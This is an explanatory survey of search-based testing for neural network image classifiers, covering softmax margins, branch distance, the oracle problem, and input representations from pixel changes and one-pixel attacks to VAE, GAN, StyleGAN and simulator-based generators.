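# Search-based testing of neural network classifiers using fitness functions

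## What a search-based test of a classifier consists of

Search-based testing looks for inputs that a neural network classifier labels wrongly. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or a numeral from 0 to 9 for a scanned digit. Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on a test set, a collection of inputs that people have labelled and that were not used in training. The result describes only that collection, and Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* that training and test sets may not cover the range of situations a classifier encounters in use. A search-based test creates new inputs. It usually starts from an input that the classifier labels correctly, changes it in many ways, measures how close each changed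 version comes to a wrong label, and continues from the closest ones.

### From an input to a label

For every input, a trained classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that class i, with logit z_i, gets the softmax probability

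p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The classifier's label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes only the digits 4, 7 and 9, and for an image of a 9 it computes the logits 1.0 (for 4), 0.1 (for 7) and 2.0 (for 9). The exponentials are 2.72, 1.11 and 7.39, and their sum is about 11.21, so the softmax probabilities are 0.24, 0.10 and 0.66, and the label is 9. A tester then thins the stroke at the top of the loop, and the logits become 1.6, 0.1 and 1.2. The probabilities are now 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35, and the label is 4. If the image still shows a 9, the classifier has misclassified it. Researchers often call the largest softmax probability the classifier's "confidence", but softmax only rescales the logits, and a confidence of 0.66 does not guarantee that the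 classifier is right in 66% of such cases.

A query is one evaluation of the classifier on one input. A tester with black-box access can only send queries and read the outputs. A tester with white-box access can also read the network's weights and use them to compute the derivatives that gradient-based attacks need. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) also describes a stricter black-box setting in which the classifier returns its label without any probabilities.

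### The oracle problem

To tell whether a classifier's output is wrong, a tester needs to know the correct one. Images generated by a search algorithm lack the human-supplied labels that images in a test set have. Software testers call any means of deciding whether an output is correct an "oracle", and the lack of one for generated inputs is the oracle problem.

Most tests of classifiers start from a seed, a labelled input that the classifier gets right, and rely on the assumption that the seed's label is correct for every input the search derives from it. Research on adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make a classifier err, relies on the same assumption. Bhambri and colleagues, for example, define the attacker's input as one that a human annotator would still place in the original class.

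Small changes make it plausible that an input keeps its seed's label, but they don't guarantee it. Maryam and colleagues show three images that are meant to depict a 9 but that a digit classifier labels as something else. One is plainly still a 9, so the classifier is wrong. Another is a readable digit but no longer a 9, so the classifier may be right and the expected label wrong. The third is not recognisable as a digit. Testers call an input valid if people recognise it as belonging to the classifier's domain, and label-preserving if it also still belongs to the seed's class. Testers cannot distinguish these cases using the classifier's scores alone, so some studies ask people to look at the images, and people reject many of them.

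### Branch distance

The method comes from the testing of ordinary programs, where the tester wants inputs that run every part of the code. Random inputs tend to miss the parts that need an unusual combination of values. McMinn (2004), in *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*, gives the example of a program that classifies triangles by their side lengths. If each length is a random whole number from 1 to 100, the chance that all three are equal, and the code for equilateral triangles runs, is 1 in 10,000.

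McMinn credits Miller and Spooner with being the first to combine actual runs of a program with a numerical search. Korel extended their idea in 1990, using the quantity now known as branch distance. A branch is one of the ways execution can go at a condition, such as "if x is at least 100". If the tester wants this condition to be true, an input with x = 42 takes the wrong branch. Branch distance measures how far the input is from meeting the condition, which is more useful than recording only that it failed. *Search-Based Fuzzing For RESTful APIs That Use MongoDB* (Ghianni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes it for this case as 100 − 42 + K, or 58 + K. The positive constant K keeps the distance above zero when a condition only just fails, as "x greater than 100" does when x is exactly 100. An input with x = 60 scores 40 + K, so the search keeps it over 42 and continues from there. Korel's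 procedure tries moving one variable up and down while the others stay fixed, and when one direction shortens the distance, it takes larger steps that way.

This gives the search a slope to follow. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) uses the condition "x equals 42", with the distance |x − 42|. From any other starting value, a small step towards 42 improves the score, so the search cannot get stuck on a plateau, where all neighbouring inputs score the same, or in a local optimum, which scores better than its neighbours but does not reach the goal. Few real programs are this easy to search. In the worst case, the search can observe only whether the condition held, so it has no guidance until it hits the target by chance. Ghianni and colleagues call this the flag problem.

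Branch distance is still commonly used. *SHIFT* (2026), a technique for speeding up such searches, scales the distance d to between 0 and 1 using the formula 1 − 1.001^(−d), so a distance of 58 becomes about 0.06. It then adds the approach level, which is the number of decisions that still separate the input's path from the target branch.

A neural network runs much the same arithmetic on every image, then picks the label with the largest score. This final comparison can stand in for a branch in the code, such as "if the image shows a 4", which the network doesn't have. For the unaltered 9 in the example to get the label 4, the probability of 4 would have to exceed the probability of 9. Korel's rule for a condition of the form "a greater than b" is to push b − a below zero, and here b − a is 0.66 − 0.24 = 0.42. The distance to the label 7 is 0.66 − 0.10 = 0.56. Any wrong label will do, and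 when either of two conditions is enough, branch testing conventionally uses the smaller distance. The result, 0.42, is the correct label's probability minus the highest probability of any other label, which is the score that Maryam and colleagues minimise. For the altered image, the score is 0.35 − 0.53 = −0.18, which is negative because the image is misclassified.

Moving from programs to classifiers changes the access a search needs and what its success means. Computing a branch distance requires white-box access because the testing tool has to insert code that reads the values at each condition. Black-box access is enough for a classifier that returns its probabilities, since these are the numbers the search needs, but if the classifier returns only labels, the flag problem recurs. In a program, reaching the branch for x ≥ 100 is not itself a failure, so the tester still has to check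 what the program does there. When a search finds an input that the classifier labels wrongly, it has found a failure, provided that the expected label still holds for that input.

### Four choices and a loop

Anyone who builds such a test has to settle four matters:

- **What may change.** The search can vary the colours of pixels, the angle or brightness of a picture, or the latent vector from which a generative model produces an image. McMinn's advice for programs carries over: a good encoding places similar inputs close together, so that a small step in the encoding makes a small change to the input.
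- **How a candidate scores.** The fitness function is the formula that ranks the candidates. Lower values are better in the branch-distance tradition.
- **How the search moves.** An algorithm decides which candidates to keep and how to derive new ones from them.
- **What counts as a failure.** A test may accept any wrong label or insist on a particular one, and it may set a limit on the amount of change or ask people to confirm the result.

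Maryam and colleagues vary latent vectors, score candidates by the difference in softmax probabilities just described, search with a genetic algorithm, and stop when the classifier first assigns a wrong label.

1. A generative model turns a seed vector into an image. If the classifier already labels that image wrongly, the test drops the seed.
2. Random noise, added to the seed vector, yields a population of 25 variants.
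3. The generative model turns the 25 vectors into images, and the classifier evaluates each of them.
4. If the lowest fitness is below zero, the test returns the corresponding image and ends.
5. Otherwise the 10 vectors with the lowest fitness survive. Recombination and fresh noise produce 15 new ones, and the loop returns to the third step, for at most 250 rounds.

The loop can use up to 25 × 250 = 6,250 queries on a single seed. The check in the first step adds one more query, and it prevents errors that the classifier was already making from being counted as results of the search.

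### Fooling images and one-pixel changes

Two early studies made evolutionary search on classifiers widely known, and they made these choices in almost opposite ways.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used no correctly classified seed. Their fitness function, which the search maximized, was the probability that the network gave to a class. The algorithm kept the best image so far for every class. In each round it picked one of these images at random, altered it, and kept the new image for every class in which it scored higher than the current best. The researchers ran the search with two encodings. The direct encoding stores every pixel value as a separate number that starts out random and mutates independently. The indirect encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes a pixel's colour from its position,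 so a single mutation can alter a whole pattern.

Directly encoded images that looked like static reached a confidence of 99.99% in fewer than 50 generations on a network that read handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%. ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder. The median confidence over all classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations with the direct encoding, compared with 88.11% after 5,000 with the CPPN encoding. The classifier and the score were the same in both runs, so the result depends heavily on what the search may change.

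Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the images would be recognisable, but the fitness function did not reward this. On the website Picbreeder, where visitors choose which pictures survive, the same CPPN encoding has produced images that people and networks identify alike. Their leading explanation is that a classifier divides the entire space of possible images among its classes, and that the region belonging to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. A search for the highest probability can therefore end up far from any real example. When they retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class, the median confidence that new CPPN images could reach on ImageNet fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but on digits fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference. The fooling images are evidence that a search with no tie to valid inputs will readily leave the classifier's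 domain. They are not misclassifications by the definition used above, because they have no correct label.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed only one pixel of each image. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. They searched with differential evolution, which forms a new candidate by adding a fraction (here half) of the difference between two candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces its parent only if it scores better. The search ran for up to 100 rounds with a population of 400 candidates. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, the fitness was the probability of a chosen wrong class, which the search raised. On ImageNet, it was the probability of the correct class, which the search lowered.

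The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images for which Su and colleagues found a label-changing pixel in three networks.

| Network | Differential evolution, Kaggle version | Random search, Kaggle version | Differential evolution, original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | 68.71 | 49.70 | 22.60 |
| Network in network | 72.85 | 41.72 | 35.20 |
| VGG16 | 63.53 | 15.57 | 31.40 |

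People usually quote the figures from the Kaggle version, which overstate the effect. That version contains blurred, rotated and otherwise degraded pictures, and Su and colleagues attacked all the images they sampled, including ones the networks already labelled wrongly. On the original version they used only correctly classified images, and the rates fell by about half or more. Prior errors cannot explain the whole drop, because the networks were right on 85% to 88% of the Kaggle images. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were also harder to fool on cleaner pictures because their accuracy and confidence were higher. The last column is therefore a better measure of how often changing one pixel overturns a correct answer. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a follow-up with the same search settings, also excludes images that the networks misclassified before the attack.

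Differential evolution beat random search on every network, most clearly on VGG16. The size of its advantage is uncertain, because Su and colleagues describe the random search as 100 attempts per image but also state that both methods had 80,000 evaluations.

On ImageNet the attack succeeded for 16.04% of the images, using an average of 25,600 queries, and the wrong class it produced had an average probability of only 22.91%. Su and colleagues attribute this low confidence to their score, which rewards lowering the probability of the correct class but not raising that of any particular wrong class. They expect other fitness functions to behave differently. Later work has mostly followed their method. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, examined 32 studies from 2017 to 2026 and found that differential evolution still dominates, that toy benchmarks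 are overused, and that inconsistent metrics make results hard to compare.

### Robustness testing and generalisation testing

The one-pixel attack is a form of what Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, call robustness testing, which stresses a trained classifier with changes that preserve the meaning of the seed. These changes can be large. In the CIFAR-10 attacks on the Kaggle images, the chosen pixel moved by an average of 123 to 145 steps per colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The changed pixel may be easy to see, but the image still shows the same object, such as a ship.

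Generalisation testing looks for new, plausible inputs, such as a 9 in a handwriting that the training set does not contain. A common form, boundary testing, concentrates on inputs for which two classes score almost equally. The search can accept any change of label or aim for one particular class, and Merabishvili and colleagues consider the targeted version usually more efficient when inputs have many dimensions. The argument for generalisation testing is that it can explore more of the input space. Maryam and colleagues object that tests which only modify existing images stay near those images and leave large parts of the space unexplored.

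This greater reach makes the oracle problem, knowing the correct label for each test image, harder. Changing one pixel almost certainly leaves the seed's label correct, but a search through the latent space of a generative model can change the whole shape of a digit, and sometimes there is no original photograph to take a label from. In two of the three kinds of generator that Maryam and colleagues compare, the expected label is the class name or text prompt given to the generator. If the prompt is for a 9 and the generator produces an image that looks like a 4, the test will report a failure even though the classifier correctly labelled the image a 4.

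## Choosing what the search may change in an input

A search can find only failures that its representation can express. The representation consists of the list of numbers that encodes a candidate and the procedure that converts those numbers into an input for the classifier. In the one-pixel attack, the list has five entries and can encode exactly the images that differ from the seed in a single pixel. This search therefore cannot reveal, for example, that a classifier misclassifies every 9 that leans to the left.

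Merabishvili and colleagues sort test generators into three families. Input-based methods alter the seed directly, model-based methods alter an explicit description of the input that a program uses to redraw it, and latent-space methods alter the vector that a generative model turns into an input.

### Pixel values

The simplest representation is the image itself. A picture from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values between 0 and 255. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, and a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528. The search adds small amounts to some or all of these values. To keep the candidate close to its seed, testers may limit the change to each pixel, the total change, or the number of pixels that change. If only a few pixels may change, a list of alterations is shorter than the whole image. Each alteration needs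 five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour, so changing three pixels in a 32 × 32 colour picture takes 15 numbers instead of 3,072.

Suppose the seed is a white 9 on a black background, and no pixel's brightness may change by more than 20. At most, the search can darken a pixel at the top of the loop from 250 to 230 and brighten the background from 0 to 20. The 9 keeps its closed loop and its stem, so the seed's label is almost certainly still right for the changed image. Any failure the search finds is therefore a sensitivity to faint noise.

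Without a limit, the search could in principle produce every possible 9, but almost every image it tries looks like static. Recognisable images make up a minuscule part of all possible images, which Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) call the semantic manifold problem in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*. They ran the same simple search on pixels and on latent vectors, aiming for the same score. The pixel search returned noise, or digits with noise on top, while the latent search returned images that looked like ordinary digits. They judged the images by eye, but the result agrees with the static-like fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues obtained from their direct encoding.

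### Rotation, blur and other transformations

A tester can also encode only the change to an image, not the image itself. *DeepEvolution* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) uses a vector whose entries are the settings of common image operations. Some operations change pixel values by adjusting contrast, brightness, blur or sharpness, or by adding small random perturbations. The others are affine transformations (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation), which move the points of the image but keep straight lines straight.

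DeepEvolution turns a vector into test images by applying the pixel-value operations one after another and then applying each affine operation separately to the result. One seed and one vector therefore give five images, one with no affine change and four with one affine change each. Ben Braiek and Khomh do not combine affine operations, because combinations are more likely to produce images that would never occur in the real world.

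The method relies on a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond to a change in the input. For example, sin(x) should equal sin(π − x), which a tester can check without knowing either value. Similarly, a classifier should give a photograph the same label after it is brightened. For images, such rules hold only up to a point, since a 9 turned upside down is a 6. Ben Braiek and Khomh therefore set the minimum and maximum value of every parameter by hand. They also compare each new image with its seed using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines differences in luminance, contrast and structure, and discard images that score too low.

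DeepEvolution can tilt the example 9 by ten degrees or shift it sideways by a pixel. Either change alters many pixels by far more than 20 levels, but the digit is plainly the same. DeepEvolution has no setting that opens the loop or shortens the stem, so it cannot produce a 9 in somebody else's handwriting.

Ben Braiek and Khomh tried seven search algorithms on 50 MNIST digits, guiding each with a score that rewards activating new neurons. Each algorithm produced between 378 and 1,702 misclassified images, and the highest total averages 34 images per seed digit. Many of these images may expose the same weakness, so the totals are a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the classifier has.

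### Curves that describe a digit

Changing the shape of a digit requires a representation that contains the shape. DeepJanus, a tool that Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, introduced, treats a digit as a drawing:

1. Potrace, a program that converts bitmaps into vector graphics, reduces the image to black and white, removes specks and fits smooth curves to the outline.
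2. Each piece of the outline is a Bézier curve. It runs from a start point P₀ to an end point P₃, and two control points, C₁ and C₂, pull it to one side or the other.
3. The search picks one of these points at random and moves it a short distance, between 0.01 and 0.6 units in the MNIST experiments.
4. A graphics library redraws the outline as a 28 × 28 greyscale image. If the result is identical to the image before the change, the search tries another move.

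The points on a Bézier curve are

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t C₁ + 3(1 − t)t² C₂ + t³P₃,

with t running from 0 to 1. Moving C₁ bends the whole segment smoothly, which is why the edge still looks like the edge of a pen stroke.

The outline of the example 9 consists of an outer edge and the inner edge of the loop. Suppose the search lowers the top of the outer edge by half a pixel. The stroke now covers only half of the pixel that had brightness 250, so that pixel's brightness drops to about 125, and its neighbours along the edge darken too. The pixel limit of 20 would have ruled out this change. After more such moves, the stroke breaks at the top, the loop opens, and the 9 starts to look like a 4.

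Many small moves can therefore change a digit so much that it no longer belongs to its class. DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar digits, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong. Riccio and Tonella ran it on two classifiers. In the examples they show, the classifier with 84.34% test accuracy fails on digits that are still clearly 5s. To make the classifier with 99.11% accuracy fail, the search had to distort the 5s until one could pass for a 9 and another did not resemble any digit.

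This representation needs no training data beyond the seeds, but it only works for subjects that outlines can describe. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) ran DeepJanus on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN), but could not run it on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, for which no suitable model of the images exists.

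### Latent vectors

A generative model learns its representation from examples, so nobody has to write one by hand. Three types of model are in common use.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the vector in a single pass. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. It also reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the vectors departs from a fixed one, usually the standard normal distribution. Reducing this divergence makes the space of vectors, called the latent space, smooth, so a small step in it usually leads to another plausible image.

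A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two networks, but they compete. The generator turns a random vector into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as generated or real. After training, the tester needs only the generator, which also produces an image in a single pass. A conditional GAN takes the desired class as a second input. GAN images tend to look more realistic than VAE images, but training is less stable and can end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a narrow range of images.

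During training, a diffusion model learns to reverse the steps by which noise gradually replaces an image. To make a new image, it starts from a vector of random noise and removes a little of the noise at each of many steps. Maryam and colleagues use a diffusion model called Stable Diffusion, and their search varies the starting noise. A text prompt naming the class guides every step, and a decoder turns the final vector into an image. A setting called the guidance scale controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Lower values give more varied images that match the class less closely.

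With a VAE, Maryam and colleagues also start from a different kind of seed: they encode a test-set photograph or digit that a person has labelled. With a GAN or a diffusion model, they draw a random vector, which has no human-supplied label.

#### SINVAD

Kang and colleagues presented SINVAD in a 2020 workshop paper and extended it in the 2024 article. It searches the latent space of a VAE by encoding a test image, adding random noise to its vector and decoding the results. Among the vectors whose images the classifier gives a new label, it favors those closest to the original image's vector, so the search ends up near the boundary between two classes.

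SINVAD's model for MNIST encodes the example 9 as a vector of 400 numbers. If the search raises one of them from 0.3 to 0.8, the decoder recomputes all 784 pixels, and the 9's stem may tilt while its loop narrows. That number has no assigned meaning, so the tester has to decode the vector to see what changed.

Averaging two images shows how latent vectors differ from pixels. Suppose the pixel at the top of the loop has brightness 250 in the 9 and 0 in an open-topped 4. Averaging the images pixel by pixel gives 125 there, and the result looks like two faint digits on top of each other. Averaging their latent vectors and decoding the result gives a single digit with a shape between a 9 and a 4. Kang and colleagues show blends of both kinds, and only the latent ones look natural throughout.

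They also tested whether people find such images ambiguous. For each of 100 handwritten digits and 100 handwritten letters, they created one image near the boundary between two classes with SINVAD, and others near the same boundary with two gradient-based attacks on pixels. About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image resembled each of the two classes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The confusion score is 5 minus the difference between the two ratings, so it is highest when an image resembles both classes equally. SINVAD's image was the most confusing in 55% of the comparisons for digits and 58% for letters, and its advantage over the next-best method was small to medium. The study supports the claim that latent search changes what people see in an image. This has a drawback for testers, because a wrong label on an image that people also find ambiguous is weak evidence of a fault.

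The generative model also limits the search. With very small latent spaces, Kang and colleagues' VAEs rebuilt an unusual 7 as a 3, a 4 or a 9. As the latent vector grew, the rebuilt digits became easier to classify, up to a plateau, and then harder again once the vector had more entries than the image had pixels. A ten-class classifier correctly labelled 67.4% of ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, 59.5% of the copies rebuilt by a very deep VAE, and 32.6% of the copies rebuilt by a simple one. Gaps in the training data limit the search too. If a collection of faces contains few people from some ethnic group, a VAE trained on it will rarely generate such faces, and the search will tend to miss failures that affect that group.

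#### What the models cost

Maryam and colleagues measured the size and speed of all three types on one graphics card. Each cell of the table gives the figures for the VAE, the GAN and the diffusion model, in that order.

| Dataset | Values in one image | Entries in the latent vector | Training time (minutes) | Time per image (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 400 / 100 / 16,384 | 6 / 9 / 405 | 0.27 / 0.7 / 961 |
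| SVHN | 3,072 | 800 / 100 / 16,384 | 93 / 86 / 572 | 4.07 / 1.75 / 1,213 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1,024 / 100 / 16,384 | 423 / 450 / 362 | 2.51 / 1.73 / 1,903 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 512 / 128 / 16,384 | 2,521 / 21,600 / 30 | 11.92 / 20.68 / 1,946 |

The training times for diffusion models are not comparable with the rest because Maryam and colleagues only fine-tuned a pretrained Stable Diffusion model on each dataset. For ImageNet, they used only two classes, teddy bears and pizzas.

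The time per image matters more, because a search generates so many images. Generating the full budget of 6,250 images per seed takes less than 2 seconds with the MNIST VAE, about 4 seconds with the GAN and 100 minutes with the diffusion model. Most searches end sooner. With the larger of two mutation sizes, searches with the diffusion model took an average of 27 rounds to produce a misclassified digit, compared with 63 for the VAE and 107 for the GAN. At 25 images per round, the diffusion model still takes about 11 minutes, compared with less than half a second for the VAE.

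In latent search, how far a typical step moves the image probably matters more than the number of entries in the latent vector. Having fewer dimensions is one of the usual arguments for latent search, but on MNIST the diffusion model had the shortest searches even though its vector is about 21 times as long as the image. Maryam and colleagues tried steps of one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of the range of values in each model's latent vectors. With the VAE on MNIST, the smaller step led to a misclassification for 4 of 99 seeds and the larger step for all 99. With both step sizes, they kept every entry within the range they had observed for that model, because their preliminary experiments indicated that this was necessary for valid images.

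On photographs, the generative models that need less compute can fail before the search begins. Of 100 seed images of teddy bears from each model, the classifier recognised 14 from the VAE, 85 from the GAN and 87 from the diffusion model. For pizzas, the figures were 25, 99 and 73.

### Style mixing in Mimicry

Adding random noise to a latent vector changes many features at once and doesn't move the image toward any particular target. Mimicry, a tool built by Weißl and colleagues, uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN that separates coarse features from fine ones. StyleGAN's mapping network turns a random vector into an intermediate vector with several layers, and its synthesis network turns those layers into an image. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mainly control overall shape and perspective, the next four control textures and finer structure, and the remaining ones affect little more than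 colour.

Mimicry moves an image towards a rival class as follows:

1. StyleGAN generates an image of the source class, for example a 9. If the classifier does not label it 9, Mimicry draws another.
2. The class with the second-highest probability becomes the rival. For the example 9 the rival is 4, with a probability of 0.24.
3. StyleGAN generates a 4, which supplies a second set of layers.
4. Mimicry blends the two sets layer by layer, w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g, where w₀ belongs to the 9 and w_g to the 4. Each layer has its own weight κ. With κ = 0.75, an entry of 0.8 in the 9 and 1.2 in the 4 becomes 0.9.
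5. The synthesis network draws the blend and the classifier evaluates it. The search then adjusts the weights until the probabilities of the two classes are nearly equal.

The search therefore varies one weight per layer rather than the hundreds of entries in the layers. A low κ in the first layers and a high κ in the rest would give the 9 more of the 4's shape but keep the 9's stroke texture. The rival class can change during the search if the boundary with another class turns out to be closer.

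Weißl and colleagues allowed Mimicry, SINVAD and DeepJanus 15,000 queries for each boundary input. They counted how often the source class was no longer among the classifier's two most probable classes, meaning the search had drifted to a boundary between other classes. On CIFAR-10 this happened in 30% of SINVAD's results and none of Mimicry's. On ten ImageNet classes the rates were 59% for SINVAD and 7% for Mimicry. On MNIST they were 1% and 0%, and the two tools' results were about equally close to the boundary. Part of Mimicry's advantage on photographs may come from its generator, because it used a StyleGAN and SINVAD used a VAE. The experiment does not separate the effect of the generator from that of style mixing.

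StyleGAN can also trade variety for realism directly through truncation, which pulls a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄ using w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄). Setting ψ = 1 leaves w unchanged, and a smaller ψ gives a more typical image. Merabishvili and colleagues combined truncation with style mixing on MNIST. At ψ = 0.6, human reviewers accepted 20 of 25 test images, compared with 11 of 25 without truncation, but a measure of the visual differences among the accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152.

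### Simulator settings

For a camera on a vehicle, the natural things to vary are the road, the traffic and the viewpoint. Riccio and Tonella also applied DeepJanus to a simulated car that steers by camera. They model a road as a smooth curve through a row of control points, which the search moves. The road must stay inside a square of fixed size and must not cross itself. The simulator then builds the road, and the car drives along it.

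A simulator knows where every object is, so it can supply the correct answer for each image, but the images may not look real. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) address this in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* with DESIGNATE, a tool that combines a simulator with a GAN. They tested segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel instead of one label to the whole image, but the same arrangement could serve a classifier. The search varies only the car's position and orientation. For each candidate, the simulator produces a map that marks every pixel as road, car, building and so on. Pix2PixHD, a GAN trained on photographs of European streets and their maps, turns the map into a realistic street scene. The network under test then segments this scene, and the map serves as the correct answer.

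The expected answer remains correct only if the GAN draws what is on the map. DESIGNATE rejects scenes in which no cars are visible, cars fill at least 40% of the image, or the viewpoint is off the road. It also rejects an image if the network does much worse on it than on the simulator's image of the same scene, since the GAN may have left out a car.

Attaoui and colleagues measured errors by intersection over union, the number of pixels that the network and the map both mark as car, divided by the number that either marks as car. A perfect score is 1. The median was 0.77 with the GAN and 0.84 without it, so the realistic images exposed more errors. On pictures of the surface of Mars, the order was reversed, and the score averaged over all classes was 0.49 with the GAN and 0.32 without it. They attribute the 0.32 to a crude simulator whose unrealistic pictures caused errors that would not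 occur in use. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a lower score does not by itself indicate a better test. In the street experiment, the network found no car pixels in a quarter of the GAN images. The automatic filter cannot confirm that each of these images showed a visible car, because an image also passes if the network had already failed on the simulator's version.

### Matching the representation to the test

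The choice depends first on which failures would matter in use. Small pixel changes directly test for failures caused by sensor noise or deliberate tampering. For dim light or a tilted camera, the tester can name the transformations in advance and set sensible limits for them. Testing with unfamiliar handwriting or unusual-looking objects requires a curve model or a latent space. Style mixing gives the most control when the concern is a particular pair of classes that the classifier may confuse. Simulators suit systems that act in a physical scene, especially when people would otherwise have to label every pixel by hand.

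A lack of training data can rule out some of these options. Pixel changes, transformations and curves need only the seeds, but a generative model needs a training set. Maryam and colleagues used the classifier's own training set, and Mimicry does the same. Weißl and colleagues still describe their method as black-box, but note that others use the term "data-box" for methods that need the classifier's data. Someone testing a commercial classifier over the internet will rarely have this data and would need a ready-made generator for similar images.

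For simple images, a simple model is the better use of the budget. A VAE for MNIST trains in six minutes and adds almost no time to each query. On photographs, a basic VAE wastes most of its seeds. Maryam and colleagues found that diffusion models produced the most usable failures on CIFAR-10 and in most of their ImageNet tests, taking about two seconds per image. Those two seconds matter less if each query to the classifier is slow or expensive, and a generator that needs fewer rounds may then take less time or money overall.

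## Scoring an input by the gap between the correct label and its nearest competitor

With a representation chosen, the tester needs a formula that tells the search which of two candidates is closer to a wrong label. Maryam and colleagues use the difference in softmax probabilities that takes the place of branch distance. For an image x with the expected label y, it is

margin(x) = p_y(x) − max_{i≠y} p_i(x),

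where p_i(x) is the probability of label i. The margin is thus the lead of the correct label over its nearest competitor. Riccio and Tonella had already scored digits this way in DeepJanus.

The margin lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when another label scores higher than the correct one. At zero, the two labels tie, and the output depends on how the software breaks ties.

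Minimising the margin therefore moves a candidate from a secure correct answer, through a tie, to an error, and the search can stop once the margin is negative. The score falls both when the correct label loses probability and when the nearest competitor gains it. Moving 0.05 of probability from the correct label to that competitor lowers the margin by 0.10, while moving it to labels that are far behind lowers the margin by only 0.05.

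### Lowering only the correct label's probability

A simpler score ignores the competitors and uses only p_y, which the search tries to lower. Su and colleagues did this in their one-pixel attack on ImageNet. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) maximises −log p_y, which ranks candidates the same way because the logarithm preserves order. *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2023) uses BMI-FGSM as its baseline, an attack that also lowers the probability of the correct label.

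With two labels, minimising the margin is equivalent to minimising p_y, because the margin is p_y − (1 − p_y) = 2p_y − 1. With more labels, a low p_y need not mean an error. A classifier with K labels is certainly right if p_y is above 0.5 and certainly wrong if it is below 1/K, but between those values p_y alone does not determine whether it is right. For 1,000 labels, that range runs from 0.001 to 0.5. An image whose correct label has a probability of 0.05 can easily be classified correctly, because the other 999 labels share the remaining 0.95, an average of less than 0.001 each. Another image may be misclassified with a probability of 0.45 for the correct label and 0.50 for a wrong one. If the first image is classified correctly, minimising the margin favours the misclassified image, whereas minimising p_y favours the correctly classified one.

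Searches on p_y can still succeed if they check the label separately. The best of the three algorithms that Qiu and colleagues tried changed the label of at least 98.9% of the images on each of three ImageNet networks, with a maximum perturbation strength of 0.05. On VGG16, one of these networks, the median search needed only three queries, so random noise was often enough and the score hardly mattered. When they reduced the strength to 0.01 on another network, ResNet-50, the rate fell to 83.5%. They did not run the same searches with a margin, so we cannot tell from their results which score is better.

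### Probabilities and logits

The tester can also compute the margin on the logits. The logit margin has the same sign as the probability margin, but its size can be very different. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives the logits (9, 2, 1), with the correct label first, and a change to the image turns them into (8, 4, 1). The logit margin falls from 7 to 4, almost halfway to a tie, while the probability margin falls only from 0.998 to 0.963.

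Softmax causes this compression, known as saturation. With only two labels, the probability margin equals tanh(m/2), where m is the logit margin. This function is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. Reducing m from 7 to 6 lowers the probability margin by 0.003, while reducing it from 1 to 0 lowers it by 0.46, roughly 150 times as much. Seeds that the classifier labels with high confidence start on the flat part.

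A tester who sees only probabilities can undo the compression. Each probability is exp(z_i) divided by the same sum, so the sum cancels when one probability is divided by another:

log(p_y / p_j) = log(exp(z_y) / exp(z_j)) = z_y − z_j.

For the logits (8, 4, 1), the two highest probabilities are 0.98114 and 0.01797. Their ratio is 54.6, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 4, which is the logit margin. ZOO, an early black-box attack that Bhambri and colleagues describe, scores images by the difference between log probabilities, so it uses logit margins without access to the logits.

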